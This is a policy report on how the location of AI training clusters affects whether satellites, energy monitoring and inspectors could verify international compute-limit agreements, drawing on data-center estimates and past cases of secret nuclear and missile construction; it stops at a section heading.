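# How the location of AI training clusters affects the verification of international compute agreements

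## What a compute agreement would check, and where large clusters stand

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Thousands of specialized chips perform them, usually over weeks or months and usually in one data center or on one campus. A large set of chips networked to train one model is called a training cluster. An international compute agreement would limit AI training by the amount of computation or hardware it uses, or require states to disclose it. This approach appeals to people who work on arms control because hardware is easier to observe than algorithms. The chips are expensive and only a handful of companies can make them, and a large cluster needs a building, cooling and as much electricity as a city.

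Those needs tie the cluster to a place. Developers now put many of their largest clusters on empty land with plentiful power, sometimes near a national border. A state checking on another would have to find these clusters, measure them and perhaps visit them. Their locations could make monitoring easier or harder, and the effect may well differ by task.

### The limits in the proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them in *How to Catch a GPU*, and found that only four set a numerical compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence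 Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The other three proposals with numerical limits, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | License or monitoring above | Limit on hardware or speed |
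|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so their ban would forbid training such a model again.

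For checking compliance, the last column matters at least as much as the first. Total computation is speed multiplied by time, and inspecting a building does not reveal how long its chips have run. A limit on hardware applies to physical objects, which have a location. The usual unit for such a limit is the H100-equivalent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, defines it as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and fill two servers.

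No compute agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the one they propose does not exist. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which invites UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". It sets no compute limit, and neither the American nor the Chinese president signed it. The Paris Call of November commits the AI companies that signed it to shutdown mechanisms, but a French safety group quoted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) thinks it lacks enforcement power. That month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that would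 work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In the most recent appeal, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do. Fauchet argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and asks who would measure compliance and how. Compliance is harder to measure for a limit on capability than for a limit on compute, because an outsider has to test a model to learn what it can do but can learn a good deal about a cluster from outside the site.

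### The verifier's two questions

In this report, the verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the state being checked. Declared sites are the facilities that the inspected state has reported under the agreement, and undeclared sites are those it should have reported but has not. The verifier has to find out whether the declared sites follow the rules and whether any undeclared sites exist. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make almost the same distinction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* when they divide violations into unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers.

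Verifiers would check what the chips are doing at declared sites and search the rest of the country for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add a third task, tracking new chips from the factory. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as thresholds fall, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Lower thresholds affect monitoring at declared sites much less, because it works chip by chip. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal obstacles and national sovereignty. A site beside a border or a military base would raise those obstacles, so their ranking of the tasks may not hold everywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one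 training run across many sites.

Three verification methods depend heavily on a cluster's location. Satellites record buildings, cooling equipment and heat. Energy monitoring uses grid records or measurements to look for a cluster's large, steady electrical load. Inspectors go inside to count chips and examine how the operator uses them.

Wasil and colleagues class the first two as national technical means, which are satellites and other intelligence methods that a state can use without the inspected state's permission. These methods detect signatures, the features of a facility that can be measured from a distance, such as cooling equipment, heat or power lines. Inspectors need the host state's consent, which a treaty would normally secure in advance. The treaty might also provide for challenge inspections, which the verifier demands at short notice because it suspects a violation, and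 for managed access, rules that let inspectors check what the agreement covers while the host shields unrelated secrets.

No single verification method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues propose combining several, with each covering gaps in the others. This works only to the extent that the methods fail independently. If the same surroundings weaken a cluster's heat signature, obscure its electricity records and delay inspectors, the verifier has fewer independent checks than it thinks.

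### Why clusters go where they go

Electricity is the first constraint on where large AI clusters are built. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment itself. Cooling and other building loads bring the total to 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak use of 11 GW. Few local grids can spare enough power for a large cluster, so developers look for places that can, or bring their own power plants.

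The campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI had reached 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power by November 2026, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. It draws power from the Texas grid, which carries a good deal of wind power, and from gas turbines beside the buildings. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, puts the turbines' initial capacity at 360 MW, based on permit documents. The turbines are an example of on-site generation, which means power plants built at or next to a data center to supply it directly, whether or not it also has a grid connection. Another developer is building a 2 GW campus just across the county line, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

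Available land drew Amazon to New Carlisle, Indiana, where it runs a campus for Anthropic. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) describes 1,200 acres of former farmland with 2.2 GW planned. In late 2026 the campus was the largest known AI data center by IT power, at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records that it cools its chips with outside air and lacks the external cooling plant that makes most large sites identifiable.

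Permitting can affect where developers put parts of a site. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW of IT power, but its owner put the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval," according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Medium-voltage lines carry the power back to the data center, according to Cleanview. Residents can also oppose a project, which gives developers who expect opposition another reason to prefer sparsely populated counties.

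In China the state strongly influences where data centers are built. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, moves them from the crowded coast toward the north and west. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, maps the largest clusters and finds them in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. These regions have some of the country's highest rates of curtailment, in which grid operators turn away wind and solar power they cannot use. The government wants data centers to use this surplus, and its new energy plan promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data center directly. By mid-2025 green sources supplied about 85 percent of the electricity that Inner Mongolia's data centers used, according to China Daily (2025).

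Inner Mongolia's computing power grew from 126,000 petaflops in mid-2025 (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second) to 315,000 by May 2026, about one-seventh of China's total, according to China Daily. Individual sites there are still smaller than the largest American ones. The VNET campus in Ulanqab, which its operator describes as built for large language models and training, has a capacity of 221 MW and should reach 700 MW in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. A newer site in the same city, the Envision Galaxy Campus, gets most of its electricity from dedicated wind farms over its own lines and is designed to hold a million AI chips, according to China Daily (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimated that it had 118 MW and 48,000 H100-equivalents when it began operating in November, so design capacity is a poor guide to what a site holds.

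In the Gulf, cheap power and empty land favor one very large site, but the threat of missile attack is a reason to spread computing across many smaller ones, which would give a verifier more places to look. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity it could use a quarter as much electricity as the country now consumes, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The war with Iran has since led the government to begin revising the plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes a network of smaller, hardened sites instead. The first gigawatt is still under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI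 Stargate UAE* projects its completion in early 2028.

### Remote, power-rich and border sites

People who discuss these places tend to conflate three properties. A remote site is far from towns and other industry. A power-rich site is near cheap or surplus generation, such as a gas field, a dam or a wind base. A border site lies near or across a national border. A site beside a dam in a mountainous border region could have all three properties, but many real sites have only one or two. Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait from Singapore, has a 473 MW data center that is very close to the border but not remote. New Carlisle is rural but not a border site. Ulanqab has abundant wind power but is less clearly remote, since it is a city with several large data centers.

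Remoteness, abundant power and a nearby border each affect a different part of the verifier's work. A large building with a cooling plant stands out on empty ground, but inspectors need longer to reach a remote site and fewer bystanders can report what they see. Abundant power can make a cluster harder to detect from electricity data. A load of about a hundred megawatts is conspicuous on a small town's network but much less so beside a plant that produces thousands, and a cluster with its own generators may barely appear in a utility's records. A nearby border affects who may fly over the land or enter it, and which government holds the records if the power comes from the other side, but it doesn't limit what satellites can see.

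### The reference cluster and its four placements

Locations are easier to compare if the cluster stays the same and only its surroundings change. The reference cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents and draws about 130 MW of IT power, or about 170 MW including cooling and other loads. The world's leading AI data centers were this size in mid-2024. By late 2026 this size was ordinary, and the cluster's 130 MW of IT power was a little below the 157 MW average for the sites Epoch AI tracks.

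Its peak speed is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format Epoch AI uses for its counts, and half that in 16-bit. That is far above the speed at which Miotti and colleagues would impose a ban, and at or above Aguirre's, depending on the format. If it trained a model at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, it would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in about three and a half hours, the 10²⁵ limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues in a day and a half, and the 10²⁷ limit in roughly five months. Under the loosest proposals, inspectors could arrive while a forbidden run was still going. Under the strictest, the run would be over before they could get there, so the verifier would have to look for unmonitored capacity rather than for a particular use of it.

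Now put this cluster in four hypothetical places.

| Placement | Where it stands | Source of electricity | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remote desert | Long-distance grid | Almost none |
| B | Gas or hydropower region | On-site generation | Power plants, wells or dams |
| C | Industrial belt near a city | Local grid | Factories, warehouses, other data centers |
| D | Border zone | Regional grid | Restricted military land, with a foreign state close by |

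Placement C has none of the three siting properties and serves as the baseline. A adds remoteness, B adds abundant power, and D adds a border. D also involves co-location, which means the data center is beside or inside another facility, in this case a military one. The border and the co-location should be considered separately, because a cluster next to an army base far from any border would raise the same worries about military secrets.

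### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Proposals set their limits in computation or chips, while satellites and electricity meters mostly provide figures in megawatts. To convert power to capacity in H100-equivalents, the verifier divides IT power by the power that each equivalent needs. For the reference cluster, the assumed figure is 1.3 kilowatts (kW) each, while Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. Real sites vary much more than that, as the estimates for late 2026 show.

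| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power for each | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5.3 kW | Nvidia H20 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | Huawei Ascend |
| Ulanqab (VNET), China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW | Huawei Ascend |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | Amazon Trainium2 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 kW | Google TPU |
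| Memphis (Colossus 2), Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | Nvidia B200 and B300 |

The sites in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *Huawei Horinger* draw almost the same power, but one has two and a half times the computing capacity of the other because they use different chips. Zhangbei uses the H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules. A verifier who measured 130 MW of IT power and knew nothing about the hardware could not tell whether a site had 25,000 H100-equivalents or 160,000. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised its view of the chips inside, though its power figure changed by only 2 MW.

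A reading from an electricity meter needs a further correction because AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so the reference cluster's computing equipment might average 80 to 105 MW on the meter.

The conversion between power and compute also changes over time. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site grows from 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW in 2026 to a projected 904,000 at 395 MW in 2028, so power per H100-equivalent falls from 1.19 to 0.44 kW. These averages understate the change because they include the older chips. Each of the five buildings has about 79 MW. The first, from 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, while the fifth would hold about 400,000, at roughly 0.2 kW each. The figures for the fifth building are forecasts, and its construction had not begun by May 2026. But the third building, which opened in the summer, already needs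 only about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent.

A treaty limit set in megawatts would therefore allow more computing power every year, while one set in H100-equivalents would apply to smaller and smaller buildings. With as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the fifth building, the whole reference cluster would need about 20 MW. Satellite searches begin to miss data centers below roughly 10 MW. A 10 MW facility would hold about 8,000 H100-equivalents at the reference cluster's ratio and 50,000 at the fifth building's.

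## Searching for undeclared clusters with satellites

A verifier looking for an undeclared cluster has to narrow a whole country down to one building. Satellites suit this work because they can photograph a site without anyone's permission and because the reference cluster is large. Because many other things are also large, the search goes in stages, from free, blurry images of the whole country to expensive, sharp images of a few places. The cluster's surroundings can help the search at one stage and hinder it at another.

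### From a province to a building

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the best public account of such a search, describes how the group finds the data centers in its database. Its researchers usually start from a tip, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. Often the tip names only a city or county, and they search satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land there, zoomed in on the buildings and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

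A treaty verifier without a tip about a cluster's location can still exclude much of a country from its search, because the reference cluster needs about 170 MW and relatively few places can supply that much. Large substations, long-distance power lines, gas fields and dams indicate where that much power may be available.

The verifier screens those areas for change, usually with free images from Sentinel-2, a set of European satellites that photograph the same ground every few days. Each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters, which is enough detail to show that someone has cleared a field. Comparing images from the same season in different years keeps most crops and snow from registering as change.

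On farmland or in forest, construction also shows up as missing vegetation. Plants reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light, so the standard measure, the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), compares the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

On a satellite vegetation index, green fields score high and bare ground scores near zero. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* found a detectable break in the index from construction at nineteen sites. At fourteen of them the index fell substantially, by a median of 0.35, and the loss stayed within the site's footprint. The same test would be of little use for placement A, because a desert has hardly any vegetation to lose.

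Satellite images can show where desert has been cleared for a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from nearly bare ground. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024, the day before the developer announced the project's start, shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. It took a sharper image from a month later to show that the line was a road.

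Change alone doesn't distinguish a data center from a warehouse. For that, Epoch AI relies on three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the building.
- A substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

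A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups warn that these features vary by country. Chinese operators often put substations inside buildings, as do some in the Gulf, where the heat is hard on outdoor equipment. Cooling plants vary too, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus has none outside.

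These features are visible only in much sharper images. The cooling towers on one building at Google's Omaha site have fans 5.5 meters across. Such a fan would cover about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel, but would be 18 pixels wide in an image with 30-centimeter resolution. The Federation of American Scientists says that most features require a resolution of at least 50 centimeters, and that the small fans on air-cooled chillers require a resolution finer than 30. A recent image that sharp costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, so the verifier buys them last, and only for the candidates that remain after the earlier steps. If the archive has no recent image of a site, the verifier orders a new one.

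Epoch AI, a small group that works mostly from public sources, estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. But its researchers focused on the biggest sites and usually had a tip, and most of the owners had announced what they were building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Scher and Thiergart also expect covert data centers to be hard to detect. A state intelligence agency has better satellites than these groups use, and it has other sources too. Still, nobody has publicly shown that satellite images alone can establish that a country has no undeclared clusters.

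### Optical, thermal and radar images

The methods described so far use optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight. These satellites need daylight and clear skies, and they capture only the outside of a building. Clouds rarely block the view in a dry region such as placement A. Over a rainy province with hydropower, one version of placement B, the verifier might wait weeks for a usable image.

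Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal frames, fences and transformers return strong echoes, and comparing two passes can show where someone has disturbed the soil. For a verifier, radar is mainly useful for filling gaps in the optical record during construction. It is poor at showing the fine detail needed to tell a chiller from a shipping container. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors whose value for tracking data centers still needs study.

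Thermal satellites record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, which helps to distinguish a working data center from an empty building. The British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, which it says shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. Its next thermal satellite, with similar resolution, went into orbit in March 2026. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, however, and mining computers give off heat much as AI chips do, so a thermal image can show that a building is in use but not what its computers are doing. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, according to government figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the largest reach 500 MW.

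Sharp optical images can also show that a building is operating. Epoch AI inferred that the cooling towers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia were running because images showed condensed vapor above them and colored fringes around the fans. The fringes appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between.

Aircraft and drones would give finer detail than any of these satellites, as well as views from the side, but the inspected state can refuse them access to its airspace.

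### How small a cluster can satellites find?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier for spotting data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Much of the literature's confidence in satellite searches rests on this result, but it includes only four misses. A classifier that caught half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. And the perfect score above 10 MW doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier flags by mistake, which matters a great deal when a search covers a whole province.

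Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10 MW figure comes from a single open analysis, which shows that satellites can detect facilities of that size but doesn't establish the smallest they can find. More effort might turn up smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not reflect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also treats facilities above about 10 MW as readily detectable, but it cites earlier work for this and so adds little independent support.

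The evidence from cooling equipment is stronger. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what equipment data centers of different sizes must place outdoors, and how many other buildings have the same equipment. They find that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to conceal, and that one with 10,000 is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. Below 10,000, the features that distinguish a data center from other buildings disappear one by one.

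| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small condensers on a 12-meter container | Much like ordinary air conditioning |

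The first row depends on the cooling equipment being unusually large for the building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center fits in a building about a tenth that size but needs the cooling plant of a much larger one. At 1 MW, this mismatch disappears. At 0.1 MW, the equipment resembles the packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

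These rows really describe megawatts, so as chips improve, each row will stand for more computing power while looking the same from above.

The usefulness of satellites also depends on the treaty's threshold. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* calculates that secretly completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level banned in the loosest proposals, within about two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s drawing an average of 32 MW. That is well above the 10 MW line. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period would need a hundredth as much, or about 200 chips and a third of a megawatt, and no satellite search would find a cluster that small, even in a desert. Location therefore matters to the search mainly when the agreement's limits are high, or when the verifier fears a cluster far larger than a run at the limit would require.

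All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a state does conceal one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they describe this range as very uncertain. The reference cluster is at the upper end of the range.

### Empty ground and crowded ground

A satellite search can fail by missing the cluster or by turning up so many false leads that the cluster is hard to pick out. The number of false leads depends heavily on what else is nearby.

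A screening method that finds every cluster but wrongly flags 1 percent of other large buildings would produce 5 false leads in a desert province with 500 such buildings and 2,000 in an industrial belt with 200,000. These building counts are illustrative. If each region contained one undeclared cluster, a flagged building would have a one in six chance of being the cluster in the desert and a one in 2,001 chance in the industrial belt. To produce only 5 false leads in the industrial belt, the method would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0025 percent, 400 times lower.

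The verifier can run a second test on the sites flagged by the first, but the two tests will probably make related mistakes. The first test wrongly flags buildings that have chillers, substations and rows of generators, as data centers do, and a sharper image will show the same equipment more clearly. If the mistakes were unrelated and the second test also had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would cut the 2,000 leads to 20. Sharp images of 2,000 sites would cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, which a government can afford, but trained analysts are harder to find than the money. No inspected state would admit inspectors to hundreds of factories on such weak evidence.

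Wide-area searches for other kinds of building show which false positives to expect. The Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a model trained to find poultry farms in Sentinel-2 data. The first version kept picking out solar farms, which are also long and arranged in rows, and which were rare when researchers collected the training images in 2014 to 2016. It also flagged isolated box stores and stretches of highway. A verifier should expect similar errors where large clusters are now built. The deserts of Inner Mongolia have few factories but many solar farms, and any classifier trained on images from elsewhere would have to learn to ignore them. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) combines image classification with change detection to study nuclear facilities,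 and a search for clusters would need both methods too.

Placement A therefore looks much better for the verifier than placement C. But remoteness also has drawbacks, and the most obvious is the size of the area to search. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometers. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so imaging the whole region once would cost at least $18 million, and the images would be out of date within months. The verifier has to rely on free images for the first pass and accept whatever they miss.

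Sharp images of remote places also tend to be older. Commercial operators use their best cameras on the places customers request, and few customers request images of empty desert. Even in the United States, the composite imagery researchers use can be out of date and may not include some new data centers, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, a site it follows closely, from nearly three years of construction and operation.

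A remote site also has fewer neighbors to notice it. In Memphis, where xAI runs its first Colossus data center, the company had an offer of permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could have shown the turbines just as well. But someone first had to suspect that they were worth counting, and people who live next to a site are well placed to do that. In placement A, the verifier would lose most of the local news, complaints and public permits that gave Epoch AI its tips.

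On balance, an undeclared cluster is still easier to find in a desert than in an industrial area. With enough money and time, a verifier can search a large area that has few archived images, since free satellites pass over empty land as often as they pass over cities. Money and time help much less in an industrial belt where thousands of buildings have the same equipment on the roof. A desert also has fewer witnesses, which is harder to make up for and matters most when the images leave the verifier unsure of what it has found.

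### The construction window

A large cluster is easiest to find during construction. Bulldozers, cranes and fresh earth cover a wide area and change from month to month, whereas a finished data center changes very little. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a site's activity afterwards.

The window for spotting a site under construction is fairly long. Among the sites in Epoch AI's first release, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects the site to have reached it, so the real times may be somewhat longer. The reference cluster needs only a sixth of that power, but construction time doesn't shrink in proportion to power.

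Horinger is a closer match in both size and setting. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running twenty months later, in June 2025, with 42 MW of IT power, and the campus reached 170 MW in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sentinel-2 satellites pass over a given place about every five days, or about 120 times in those twenty months. If clouds had obscured the site on four out of five passes, the verifier would still have had about 24 clear images.

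The features that identify a data center appear near the end of construction. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into stages, from site clearing through foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding to cooling and substations, then commissioning. For much of that time, the site could be almost any large facility. One building at Horinger still lacked its cooling and backup generators in June 2025 and was running by August 2026. A verifier that waited for proof would have had about a year to act before the building was running, compared with nearly three years if it had asked about the unexplained clearing.

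Satellite images are a more reliable guide to construction progress than company announcements. At Ajman, the developer reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows the foundations still unfinished, and another suggests that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Under a treaty, verifiers would make the same comparison to test a state's declarations about when a site will open.

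Building at a remote site leaves more for satellites to detect. In placement C, a developer may find roads, drains and a substation already in place, or move into an existing building and clear no land. Placement A requires building a road to the site, leveling the ground, housing the workers and running a power line across open country. The road and power line extend for many kilometers, so they are easier to notice in a coarse image than the building they lead to, and they can be followed to find it. Placement B requires less construction if the area already has roads and pipelines for its wells or dams.

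Verifiers can also study a site's construction after it has finished, using archived satellite images such as those from Sentinel-2, which go back to 2015. If an agreement came into force in 2028, a verifier that found a large building it could not explain could look through earlier images to see when construction began and what arrived afterwards. High-resolution images are less dependable for this, because someone must have ordered them at the time. Images taken before the roof went on can also show the layout of the halls, which helps to estimate the capacity of the finished site.

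### Silos, a reactor and a mountain

Governments have built large secret projects in empty country before, and some of them came to light in time.

In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find three fields of missile silos, roughly 300 silos in all, under construction in the deserts of northern and western China. Work on the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province, had begun in early 2020, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California reported the field publicly at the end of June 2021. The excavations lay about three kilometers apart in a grid, many under inflatable domes like those China had already used at a missile training area. A second field, near Hami, became public that July, about five months after construction started. American military officials suggested that they had already known, so the public dates may overstate how long detection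 took.

The silo fields are the best evidence that empty land helps the searcher, but they also show that the searcher needs to know what the target looks like. The researchers knew what a Chinese silo under construction looked like, just as Epoch AI's researchers knew what an Amazon data center looked like before they found the ones in Mississippi. The silo fields slightly overstate how easily satellites could find the reference cluster, because a silo field repeats the same pattern over hundreds of square kilometers, while the cluster would be a single campus. However, a data hall is much bigger than a silo.

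Satellite images alone did not identify Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, which was built in the desert near the Euphrates from around 2001. American analysts noticed the building in the images but could not work out its purpose, because it lacked most of the outward features of a reactor. Photographs from inside, which Israeli intelligence obtained in early 2007, settled the question, and Israel bombed the building that September, when it was close to completion. The remote location had not made it easier to tell one large, plain building from another. An AI cluster is usually easier to identify than Al Kibar was, because its cooling plant and generators stand outside. A design without visible cooling, like Amazon's, would make a cluster harder to identify, as in the Syrian case.

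Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a second enrichment plant. Work inside the mountain had begun by 2006, and American officials said they had followed it for several years. Satellites could record the tunnel entrances and the activity around them, but analysts needed other intelligence to establish what the tunnels were for. The discovery still came early enough to be useful, since no centrifuges were in place when IAEA inspectors arrived that October.

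Analysts can sometimes estimate the progress of underground construction from surface activity. When Iran began building a new centrifuge hall inside a mountain at Natanz, researchers used AI tools to track the construction workers and estimated in 2021 that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion (Defense One, 2021). However, they already knew where to look and roughly what Iran was building.

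In all these cases, satellites were good at detecting large construction projects, but they showed a project's purpose only where it had an outward pattern that analysts could recognize. Secrecy at Al Kibar and Fordow failed because of people and documents. A remote cluster would have few neighbors to notice it, but it would still employ hundreds of builders and technicians who could reveal its existence.

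### Surroundings that weaken the view from above

Underground construction hampers optical imaging most, because it leaves only entrances, vents and excavated earth visible. But the reference cluster would still have to release about 170 MW of heat into the air or water somewhere throughout training. Fordow, Iran's underground centrifuge plant, may make underground clusters look easier to hide than they would be, because a centrifuge plant needs far less power.

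Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a state is less likely to use underwater data centers to evade an agreement than to use underground or industrially disguised sites on land, though the risk is not zero.

Industrial surroundings make a cluster harder to recognize, even when all its equipment is visible. In placement C the difficulty comes from the number of similar buildings, as the false-alarm calculation shows. In placement B there may be few buildings, but power stations have their own cooling towers, substations and exhaust stacks, so equipment that would stand out in an empty desert looks normal beside them. The Federation of American Scientists warns of a milder form of this confusion, in that a substation next to a data hall may serve some other facility. Abundant power can therefore cancel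 part of the advantage that remoteness gives the verifier, and a desert site beside a large gas plant may be harder to recognize than one at the end of a long transmission line.

In placement D, the adjacent army base makes the cluster harder to identify by satellite, because military land is full of new roads, fences, generators and large unmarked buildings that their owners have legitimate reasons not to explain. The border makes no difference, since a satellite photographs both sides on the same pass. A verifier would probably notice the reference cluster within months of the first earthworks, but might then spend years unable to establish the building's purpose from above, as American analysts did with Al Kibar.

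## Estimating a cluster's capacity from images and heat

A verifier that has found a data center still has to judge whether it exceeds the treaty's limit. The chips are indoors, but nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. This equipment is the best outside evidence of a site's capacity. How well a verifier can estimate capacity from it depends on the local climate, the water supply and the documents that authorities publish.

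### From fans to megawatts

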